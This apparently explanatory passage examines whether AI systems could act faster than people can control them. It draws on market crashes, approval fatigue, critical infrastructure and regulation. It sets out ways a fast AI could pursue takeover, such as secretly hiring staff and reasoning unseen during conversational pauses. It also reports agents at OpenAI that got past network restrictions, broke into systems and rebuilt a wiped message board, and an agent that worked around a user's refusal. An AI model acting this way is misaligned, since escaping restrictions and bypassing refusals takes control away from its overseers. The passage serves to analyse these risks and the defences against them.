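Their explanation is that people still review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. They express this as an *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily more of one ingredient makes up for a shortage of another. Zero would mean that the two go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Their estimate for code and human effort is 0.25. If θ is how strongly each stage's output depends on what it receives from the stage before (they estimate 0.75) and σ is the elasticity, the most that an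 unlimited supply of code could multiply the output of the next stage is

(1 − θ)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup> = 0.25<sup>−1/3</sup> ≈ 1.6

provided that people put no more effort into that stage than before. With an elasticity of one half, the formula becomes 1/(1 − θ), which is the ceiling in Amdahl's law.

Gains in output can also be lost between releasing software and getting people to use it. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months did not rise. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to discover apps than they had before, but we can't tell which from these data.

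The study measures how much developers produce in a week, which is closer to throughput than to the time one program takes from start to finish. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. The bottleneck also moves as the tools improve. Autocomplete helped only with typing, but later agents also prepare changes for review, and Demirer and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to move people to the end of the process and use AI to cut the red tape around approvals. Some human steps exist because AI can't do them yet, but others exist because somebody wanted a person to check, and a company in a hurry can drop those checks.

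### Does a fast mind have to wait?

People who object to comparing dangerous AI to the slow-motion film of the railway platform argue that faster thinking doesn't always lead to faster action. A drone controlled by a mind 100 times faster than ours still flies, turns and refuels at the speed of a drone, and any plan that needs human help can move only as fast as the humans do. They add that thinking faster doesn't give an AI information it lacks, such as plans people make in a room without electronics.

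Those who defend the comparison answer that a fast mind can use the time it spends waiting. It could talk to thousands of people at once, giving each its full attention, and if one refused to help, it could call another. It could earn money from many online jobs at once, start a company, and hire employees who believed their boss was travelling. Before every sentence, it could consider several replies and check its facts without the person on the phone noticing a pause.

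The critics remain largely unconvinced, because the employees would still work at human speed and thousands of calls from a stranger would attract attention. Leading a revolution has also tended to require personal presence and unpublished knowledge. The defenders reply that if people slow an AI system down, systems that don't rely on people will have an advantage over those that do. They add that secrecy would do little to help a side that had only four days in a war for every 365 its opponent had.

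Of the defenders' two main advantages, talking to thousands of people at once and preparing each move, only the second depends on serial speed. The first takes throughput, which many slow copies of a model could provide as well as a few fast ones. At 750 tokens a second, a model could write about 280 words of private reasoning during a half-second pause in conversation. While somebody talked for five minutes, it could write about 170,000 words, the length of two novels. It might not use that reasoning well, since the models that Epoch AI tested on its own research tasks tended to stop at their first attempts.

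Amdahl's law doesn't account for any of this, because it measures how long a task takes and not how well it is done. It also averages over the whole task, whereas premise 2, that AI systems can act before people can respond, may depend on one step. A burglar can spend months planning a theft that takes thirty seconds. The police benefit from those months only if the burglar does something that somebody might notice, such as buying tools or asking about the alarm. People could similarly notice an AI system hiring staff or ordering equipment, but they are much more likely to miss its thinking inside a data centre.

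### How long the limits last

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay about the good that AI could do, tried to work out what would hold back even his country of geniuses. Economists talk of the returns to labour or capital. An air force that has run out of planes, for instance, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wanted to ask the same about the returns to intelligence, and he listed five things that might run short:

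- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals, hardware and people all take their time, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the last;
- data, which particle physicists lack however clever they are;
- the complexity of systems so chaotic that no intelligence could predict them much further ahead;
- constraints from humans, such as laws, clinical trial rules and habits;
- the laws of physics.

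He rejected both the idea that such an AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He expected these limits to constrain the AI heavily at first, but he expected it to find ways around most of them over time, for instance by developing a laboratory test that replaces a slow experiment on animals. In terms of Amdahl's law, a clever enough system could raise *p* as well as *s* by replacing some of the waiting with thinking.

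Amodei's main evidence comes from biology, where he once worked. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in the field. He thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes. If he is right, many delays that seem to be due to slow natural processes happened because nobody had yet thought of the right idea. However, his examples are all successes, and it is easier to see afterwards that a discovery could have come sooner.

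One reader, in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thought this too cautious. For most of the bottlenecks on the list, the reader didn't see how anyone could be sure there was no way to speed them up or get around them, especially with AI systems far beyond the level Amodei describes. That is a fair complaint about the distant future, but it gives no reason to expect the limits to disappear quickly, and how much time people would have depends on how quickly they disappear.

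The fourth item on the list matters most for the question of danger. Amodei assumes that an AI with good aims would respect the constraints people impose, and he adds that without this assumption the subject becomes risk. Medicine makers run years of trials because they want their product to be safe and legal to sell, but someone making a poison has no such reason to wait. The law and other people's consent slow helpful projects more reliably than harmful ones, whereas inertia and the growth rate of cells slow both.

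### Where speed matters most

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slow but call speed limitations "irrelevant in most areas", because most work requires neither long chains of rapid calculation nor quick reactions. When a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep overall control.

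They also compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero needed only hours. Self-driving cars learned through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but this took more than two decades because each round put cars on real roads and safety limited how far the next round could go.

They are probably right about most jobs. A teacher, a nurse or a judge would gain little from reacting in a millisecond. Their argument is weaker as a reply to the fear of fast machines. They treat speed mainly as quick reaction or rapid calculation, and leave out the advantage of arriving better prepared. And even if speed matters in only a few tasks, fast machines could still be dangerous if those tasks involve systems that many lives depend on.

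The main exceptions are areas where the action is itself an electronic signal, so a decision can be carried out almost immediately. On a computer network, a command can take effect within milliseconds on a machine in another country, which is partly why automated cyberattacks are hard to stop. In financial markets, a system can act on a decision to sell just by sending an order. Communications are a mixed case, since a system can send a million messages at once but people still read them at their own pace. Warfare is mixed too. Intercepting a missile or jamming a radar leaves no time for discussion, while moving an army takes weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

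In these areas, how much speed is enough depends on the opponent as well as the task. An investor needs to buy a share within a thousandth of a second only because another buyer might get there first. Rival traders, hackers and enemy air forces can also get faster, and each improvement on one side gives the other a reason to remove another slow step from its own decisions. The reactor is easier to manage in this respect, because uranium doesn't speed up when the control system does.

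## Can people stay in control of machines that act faster than they can react?

People can control a machine only if they can stop or correct it in time. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and step in "while intervention can still alter the outcome". These steps take time, and a fast machine can do a lot of harm while people are still working out what has gone wrong.

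### Control as a loop with a delay

In the simplest case, a fault does harm at a steady rate until somebody stops it:

harm before a stop = harm per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to act)

Suppose a faulty program pays $1,000 a minute into the wrong accounts. If the staff take five minutes to notice, three to agree what to do and two to shut the program down, the fault costs $10,000. With the same fault and staff, a program that makes payments 100 times faster would lose $1 million in those ten minutes. To keep the loss at $10,000, the staff would have to notice, agree and act within six seconds.

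Delay costs far more when the problem itself grows. If it doubles at regular intervals, then

size at the stop = starting size × 2<sup>delay ÷ doubling time</sup>

A computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, might start on one machine and double its reach every minute. It would be on 32 machines after five minutes and 1,024 after ten. So taking ten minutes to respond instead of five doubles the loss from the payment fault, but leaves 32 times as many machines to clean up after the worm. (The growth slows eventually, because the worm runs out of machines it can infect.)

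People can't shorten their own part of the delay much. Someone might need ten seconds to read and understand a warning, and in that time OpenAI's Ultrafast mode could write about 5,600 words. The main way to shorten the total delay is to have machines do some of the detecting, deciding and acting. Stock markets have had automatic trading halts since the crash of 1987. Official investigations of two later accidents show, minute by minute, what such halts can do and what happens without them.

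### The crash of 6 May 2010

*Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of an investigation by staff at two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Share prices were already falling on the day of the crash because of the debt crisis in Europe. At 2:32 p.m., an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program's target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the fund had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand.

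High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell rapidly and hold little for long, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. By 2:45 these traders were passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Offers to buy fell to less than 1% of their level that morning. The price of the E-Mini dropped more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and about a third of that fall came in the last 15 seconds.

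The final plunge was too fast for anyone to interrupt. The price fell by 12.75 points in about half a second, and the last six points took five thousandths of a second, according to *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010). Donohue ran CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-Mini trades. At 2:45:28, an automatic rule on that exchange stopped trading for five seconds. The exchange kept accepting new orders during the pause, which gave buyers time to arrive. The price steadied when trading resumed and rose by nearly 4% in the next three minutes.

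Donohue had an obvious interest in praising his own company's brake, but the regulators' staff also concluded that a pause can give people time to reconsider and programs time to reset. The behaviour of individual shares supports that conclusion. Stock exchanges had no equivalent pause, and some shares went on falling after the E-Mini had begun to recover. More than two minutes after that recovery began, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell to one cent. The comparison isn't perfect, because far more people trade the E-Mini than any single share, and it might have recovered faster even without the pause.

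Automatic pauses also did some of the damage. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether something was wrong. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but when many withdrew at once, hardly any buyers remained. Some sell orders then matched placeholder bids of a penny, which firms had posted only to meet a rule requiring them to always quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. By about 3:00, people had checked their data and returned to the market, and most prices were back to normal. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel the worst trades.

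An automatic rule stopped the fall in the E-Mini, while people took about a quarter of an hour to bring individual shares back up. People could also undo part of the damage afterwards, because a trade is only an entry in a record. Prices hadn't fallen far enough to trigger the market-wide circuit breakers. In June, the SEC approved new circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five.

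### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. On 1 August 2012, a mistake in a software update cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to one of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market. A technician had installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

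The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to stop once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved that counter and did not retest the function. The new code reused the flag that turned the old function on. When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server activated the function, and it kept sending orders because it did not register that the first ones had been filled.

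Customers had placed 212 orders, but in about 45 minutes Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

Knight had good chances to notice the problem sooner. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error in the router, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit or raise an alarm, it wasn't connected to the router, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the firm stayed connected to the market.

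The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the account's limit in less than a second. If Knight had connected that limit to the router, the limit could have stopped the orders almost at once. Even a limit of $200 million would have stopped them in about 80 seconds. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for Knight, in its first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to have such controls.

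The original mistakes in both accidents were ordinary, and speed caused most of the damage. A person placing an order by hand every five seconds would have placed 540 in 45 minutes, and would probably have suspected a problem after the first few dozen. The SEC made the same point in its order, warning that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A brake can limit the damage if it works as fast as the machine. The E-Mini's exchange had such a brake, but Knight relied on someone remembering a limit.

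The programs in both accidents were nothing like language models. They followed simple rules and did very little thinking, so both cases are evidence only about the speed of action. Both also happened in trading, where a five-second halt does little harm, whereas cutting off a city's electricity or water is harmful in itself.

### When approval becomes a formality

With a human in the loop, a harmful action has to wait until somebody has checked it, but the system can go no faster than its reviewers. If an agent asks for permission every ten seconds and a proper check takes a minute, keeping up takes six people. A human on the loop lets the system run at full speed but can respond only after it acts, so harm builds up in the meantime, as it did at Knight.

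When an agent works faster than its user can review, most users check less carefully or stop checking rather than hire more reviewers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on people's files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't include enough information for the user to make a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

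People who keep checking tend to get less strict. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked how reviewers treated code from AI agents over time. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% came to approve more. They may have learned that the agents' work was good, but reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which suggests that habit played a part. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating a long run of approvals as a sign of trust, because people may click "allow" out of fatigue or to get on with their work. Refusing didn't always help. One person interviewed for the study turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

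Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their submissions to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can examine, and notes that it can go unnoticed for a long time before anything fails. Reviewers may also lose the skills needed to spot a failure.

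*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. An organisation under this illusion may be worse off than one that knows it has no human check.

One remedy is for agents to ask for approval less often. In its submission to the same consultation, Microsoft argued that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person. If the agent that asks every ten seconds sent only one request in six to its reviewer, one person could check all of those properly, provided that some method reliably picked out the requests that needed review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests ways to keep people attentive, such as moving them between tasks, flagging careless approvals and removing incentives to approve by default.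 These measures can make checks more thorough, but most of them also make checks slower.

### What happened when one company doubled its output

Software companies keep detailed records of who checked what, so they are a good place to see how well people review work under pressure. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with the help of AI. By April 2026, the average developer submitted about 44 code changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

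The number of people reviewing those changes grew much less than the number of changes, and the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by giving more of the work to automatic reviewers:

| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automatic review | about 19% | about 84% |

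Since the company was also producing about three times as many changes in total, the number that no person had reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and if anything it fell slightly. Nor did developers make unusually many bug fixes in the two weeks after changes made with AI. This is evidence in favour of faster review, and the company's software did not break down within a year.

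But a developer reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem with it. If people look less closely, they may find fewer faults even when there are more to find, so a steady rate of reversals could mean either that the code is good or that faults are being missed. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain later, and conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The results are also weak evidence of what would happen without any review, because automatic reviewers were checking most of the changes by the end. And mistakes in software are relatively easy to undo, since a developer can restore the old version of a program much more easily than recover a payment or an e-mail.

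Human review has thinned at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with public AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on changes made with AI as reviewers had written on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no sign of AI use. AI writes wordier code, which would lower the first figure even if reviewers were equally careful, but this doesn't explain the second figure as easily.

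### Can narrow tools handle the fast parts?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that requiring a person to approve every action is an extreme and poor way to control AI. Either the person ends up approving actions without really checking them, or the company loses business to a competitor with a less safe system. They prefer methods borrowed from engineering. Narrow automatic tools would handle the parts that happen too fast for people, as they do in a nuclear reactor. They also suggest monitors that call a person when something looks wrong, fail-safes that put a broken system into a safe state, and circuit breakers that stop a system at a preset threshold. They would give each system only the access it needs and make its actions reversible where possible.

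A circuit breaker shortens the delay before the system stops, limited access reduces the harm it can do per minute, and reversible actions reduce the harm that remains afterward. People still have an important role because they choose the threshold for stopping. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that stock exchanges write their rules for stopping while everyone is calm.

A reactor suits this approach unusually well. Instruments can detect its main dangers by measuring a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and engineers know in advance which readings are dangerous. A reactor can't devise ways to prevent a shutdown, and inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction, although the fuel still needs cooling.

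A general-purpose agent that answers e-mail, writes code and pays bills is much harder to control. Its operator can easily cap some things, such as how much it spends in an hour or how many files it deletes. A cap like that would have prevented most of Knight's losses. But no simple measurement shows whether an e-mail gives away a secret or whether the agent has misunderstood its instructions. An agent can also do serious harm with a single message to the wrong person, which a limit on how often it acts would not prevent.

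Agents may also find a way around a brake. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief from a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, describe an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. Agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI wiped the message board they had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI therefore took about two months to recognise the problem, whereas Knight's staff saw theirs within minutes and were delayed mostly by finding and stopping the fault.

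Where there is no gauge to rely on, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that language models could judge whether an agent's proposed actions are safe, and that simpler, more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable ones. Such a monitor can read a suspicious e-mail as fast as the agent writes it. But it is not a narrow tool, and checking it takes more than comparing a number with a threshold. People would be relying on one AI system's judgement of another, and would still need to decide what to do when the monitor raised an alarm.

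Competition also makes it harder to pause machines. A market-wide halt works because everyone has to obey it. On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture's shares under its own rule, and according to Donohue, orders probably went to other exchanges that had no such rule. The price kept falling. A company that pauses its AI agents may similarly lose customers to one that doesn't, and an army in battle has even more reason to keep its machines running. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to prevent such races in ordinary industries, as it has in aviation.

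Their reply therefore works well for harms that people have foreseen and can measure, as long as every competitor must accept the same brake. Knight's accident was of that kind, and many accidents with agents will be too. The reply works less well when the harm depends on what an action means, or when the system keeps trying after someone blocks it.

### When events in general move too fast

Societies also notice problems, decide what to do and act, but they take months or years. AI Impacts' argument that people could lose control because events move too fast is mostly about this slower process. The argument has four versions, and a circuit breaker addresses only the one about fast-acting AI systems. The other three are about new AI systems that arrive before anyone has updated the tests and rules written for the last ones, new weapons and other technologies that nobody has prepared a defence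 against, and social changes that happen faster than laws and institutions can adapt.

AI Impacts also lists five counterarguments. The first is that it's unclear whether AI will speed up progress much more than other technologies do. The second is that the same argument seems to justify worrying about many technologies that turned out to be tolerable. The third is that predicting something as rare as the destruction of humanity requires strong evidence. These three mainly challenge the claim that humanity might not survive, and are weaker responses to the worry about smaller disasters. The fourth is that civilisations' survival may never have depended much on deliberate steering, so losing it would matter less. That is hard to test, though the market halts introduced after the crashes of 1987 and 2010 suggest that deliberate steering helps with smaller problems.

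The most important objection is that AI will speed up the response as well as the danger. An AI system might spot an unusual disease in hospital records or find a weakness in a program before an attacker does. Whether this is enough depends on how much of the response gets faster. Suppose a new kind of fraud doubles every ten days, and a country takes ten days to notice it, ten to decide what to do and ten to act. The fraud grows eightfold before it stops. If AI cuts the time to notice it to one day, but also helps the criminals so that the fraud doubles every five days, the country responds in 21 days instead of 30 and the fraud still grows about 18-fold. To hold it to eightfold, the country would have to notice, decide and act within 15 days.

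Amdahl's law also applies to defenders, whose slowest steps limit how much AI can speed up their response. AI can help most where the response is electronic, such as blocking a payment or repairing a program, and less where a parliament has to vote or a hospital has to train its staff. A government could speed up a decision by letting a machine make it within limits that people have agreed beforehand. This works only for dangers that somebody has foreseen, so the argument from pace is most worrying when it concerns unforeseen ones.

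People usually discover the dangers of such machines through accidents. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in 2021 about "warning shots", early failures that reveal a danger before it becomes overwhelming. He argued that if the first serious warning shots come very shortly before highly capable AI systems that can plan strategically, researchers and governments will have less time to act on what they have learned.

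Safeguards can take a long time to put in place, even when everyone agrees that something went wrong. After the stock market crash of May 2010, the SEC took five weeks to approve circuit breakers for individual shares, and regulators took nearly five months to publish their full report. The rule that Knight broke came into force in July 2011, and a year later the firm still lacked adequate controls. The 2010 crash was also easy to recognise as a warning, because it was visible on trading screens across the country. The first sign of the incident at OpenAI was odd network traffic, and the engineers who saw it did not know for two months that it was a warning.

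## How much critical infrastructure do AI systems control, and could they take control of more?

A water company can give an AI system control of its pumps, or the system can gain control by breaking in. Premise 3 states that AI systems control critical infrastructure or could gain control of it, so it covers both cases. In an intermediate case, a person uses an AI system to break in, and the person, not the system, gains control. Most of the attacks that governments warned about in 2026 were of this kind.

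Control here means being able to send commands to *operational technology* (OT), the computers that open valves, start pumps and switch power lines on and off. Utilities try to keep these separate from the office computers that handle e-mail and bills.

### Advice, supervised action and independent control

Machines have run much of this equipment for decades without any AI. A simple controller refills a tank when the water falls below a mark, and a protective relay disconnects a power line in a fraction of a second when the current or voltage leaves its safe range. Operators now add AI to this automation with varying degrees of authority. It can advise the staff, act while they supervise, or run a process by itself. Examples of all three existed by late 2026:

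| | Electricity | Water | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advises** | Forecasting demand | Spotting leaks | Predicting equipment faults |
| **Acts under supervision** | Early trials of agents at battery, solar and wind farms | Adjusting the air supply at sewage works | Cooling data centres |
| **Runs a process by itself** | Charging and discharging large batteries | Matching pumping to expected demand | Putting mobile transmitters to sleep when traffic is low |

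The most familiar use of AI in critical infrastructure is to give advice that a person still has to act on. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* mentions utilities that use AI to forecast energy demand and transport networks that use it to route traffic. According to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US officials also use AI to find weak points in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another.

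Operators may choose to give an AI system direct control after it has proved useful as an adviser, as Google did in its data centres. In 2016 an AI system built by Google's DeepMind laboratory recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff entered them by hand. The recommendations were good, but entering them was a lot of work, so by 2018 Google let the system change the settings itself every five minutes. Operators set the limits it had to stay within, a local control system checked each command, and staff could switch the AI off at any time. The energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over the first few months.

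Other industries may be going the same way. Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that electric grids, factories and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, where its output directly changes a physical process. He describes early adopters who have installed AI controllers, and others who are exploring agents for battery farms, solar farms, wind farms and mines. Lee sells security to such operators and so has a reason to overstate AI's role, but he says only that they are "exploring" agents, which suggests that general-purpose agents do not yet run much.

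The programs that already run a process by themselves are mostly narrow. Tesla's software controls when some large batteries charge and sell electricity back to the grid. Dutch water companies have long used programs that learn an area's daily pattern of demand, forecast the next two days and adjust production to match. Such a program can control a pump, but it can't write an e-mail, look for a way into another computer or form a plan. A bad forecast on a hot day could still leave a town short of water, but that failure would be more like Knight Capital's than like that of an agent that works around whatever blocks it.

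Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a way to decide how much authority to grant AI systems. They would let machines balance a grid within milliseconds, because people are physically too slow. Routine operation and maintenance would have a human on the loop. Restoring service after a failure would have a human in the loop, because a mistake could cause great harm. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits, and AI would work only within them. They propose this last rule because AI learns from past data, which tend not to include the worst crises.

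These categories can mislead, because an AI system classed as an adviser may have more influence than that label suggests. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on AI in infrastructure, imagine a grid operator whose AI assistant reads manuals, incident reports and notices from suppliers. Somebody has tampered with one of those documents. During an emergency the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure, and a tired operator accepts it. Formally, the AI only gave advice and a human made the decision. The scenario is invented, but it is well documented that people who supervise software agents tend to approve actions without much checking. Thapa and colleagues also warn of "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use for troubleshooting or writing code without telling anyone, so the organization can't limit those tools'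 influence.

The share of critical infrastructure that AI systems control is unknown, because nobody keeps a public count of the valves, breakers and transmitters they operate. In the examples, AI runs particular processes inside power, water and telephone networks, but no one has reported an AI system controlling a whole national grid.

### Dependence in both directions

In December 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Load-Bearing*, a study of AI in American infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They add that "the dependencies run both ways", since AI needs electricity and water for its data centres and telecommunications to carry its data.

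When AI systems and infrastructure depend on each other, some failures are harder to recover from. Suppose a grid operator relies on an AI system in a distant data centre to plan the restart after a blackout. The data centre has backup generators, but they need fuel, and its link to the operator runs through telephone exchanges that may also have lost power. If the generators run out of fuel or the link fails, the operator has to restore some electricity without the AI system before it can use it to plan the rest of the restart.

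Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled ever since with the attacks those connections made possible. The stakes are higher this time, because a bank's faulty model might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while a faulty control system at a utility might cut off power or water. They also expect AI to replace some of the staff, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course later. They want safeguards added now, before adding them becomes too costly.

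An operator can formally withdraw an AI system's authority in a moment, but if the people who knew how to run the plant by hand have retired, switching off the AI also shuts down the plant. The operator then has a strong reason to keep running a system they doubt, whatever its aims are. An AI system can gain this kind of control without deceiving anyone, and a supplier's bankruptcy could expose the dependence as easily as a fault could. Lee asks operators whether they could go back to manual or older systems if an AI product disappeared overnight, and he advises them to keep that ability.

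Pendleton and colleagues describe a trend more than the current level of dependence on AI. "Becoming essential" leaves open how many utilities could still manage without AI today, and that number is probably very different for demand forecasting than for battery control.

Some people want governments to treat AI itself as infrastructure. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarises a proposal from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which says that one attack on AI companies or their data centres could affect many industries at once. Shared software makes this worse, because small utilities that all rent the same model may make the same mistake at the same time, whereas programs they wrote separately would have different faults.

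### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Just after 12:30 p.m. on 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. The blackout, which AI did not cause, is a well-documented example of how a failure spreads through a grid and what stops it.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, reconstructed the events in a report that October. Power and voltage on the grid had swung back and forth twice in the preceding half-hour. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines, but these steps also raised the voltage. At 12:32:57 a transformer in the province of Granada disconnected, cutting off about 355 megawatts of generation. Within about 20 seconds, plants in Badajoz, Seville and other provinces had also disconnected, bringing the total loss to more than two gigawatts. The Spanish and Portuguese grids had both collapsed within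 27 seconds of the failure in Granada.

The voltage on a grid has to stay within limits, and many of the power plants help to hold it down. When it rose too far, relays disconnected one plant after another to protect the equipment from damage. Each disconnection left the grid less able to hold the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and tripped the next relay. Automatic systems then cut off groups of customers, which is the standard remedy when a grid has too little generation. But lines that carry less power tend to have higher voltage, so cutting off customers could not stop this collapse.

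Most of the relays were doing what their owners wanted, and so were the trading firms' programs that all stopped buying at once in May 2010. Twenty-seven seconds was also far too short for operators to notice the problem, agree on its cause and act.

Mobile networks failed as their backup batteries ran down, and rescuers helped tens of thousands of passengers off stranded trains. News reports linked at least eight deaths to the outage, three of them from the fumes of a household generator. Spain's main employers' association estimated the economic loss at about €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual output.

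Relays had spread the failure, but other relays contained it at 12:33:21 by cutting the overhead lines between Spain and France. The rest of Europe kept its power, apart from a brief interruption in a small part of south-west France. Relays at the power plants had also prevented serious damage, so nearly everything still worked when it was reconnected. Engineers followed restart plans written years before. They began with hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power and with electricity from France and Morocco, then restored separate areas and joined them together. Portugal's transmission grid was working again soon after midnight, and Spain's by about four in the morning.

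A blackout of this size is therefore a serious accident, but a modern country can recover from it in a day if its equipment survives and its engineers know what to do. Recovery would take much longer if the equipment were destroyed, since a large transformer can take two years or more to replace. This suggests what to protect first in a control room that uses AI. Relays that work without the AI system, staff who can operate by hand and a restart plan that doesn't need the cloud would limit the damage whether the cause was high voltage, a bad model or an intruder.

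### What the rules require

Governments have been quicker to encourage infrastructure operators to adopt AI than to regulate how operators use it. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed infrastructure providers to integrate AI into their daily operations.

Five months later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several allied countries published the main guidance on how to do so, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It asks operators to understand the particular risks of AI, use it only where there is a good case for it, test it, make someone accountable for it, keep human oversight and make sure the system can fail safely. It also strongly advises against letting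 language models make safety decisions in industrial systems. The advice is sensible but voluntary. Grid companies in North America must also follow security standards, but these were not written with AI in mind.

The European Union's AI Act counts an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running electricity, gas, heating or water supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger people or property. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the Act allows fully automatic operation. But makers must document these systems, monitor them after sale, report serious incidents, and design them so that competent people can oversee them. Where relevant, the design must include limits that the system can't override. These duties probably wouldn't apply to a system that only forecasts how much gas a company should buy.

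None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article of July 2026, explains that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists by name, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery. In the meantime, European utilities that install an AI controller can follow the duties voluntarily. Control equipment often stays in place for decades, so systems bought during the delay may too.

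### Could AI systems break in?

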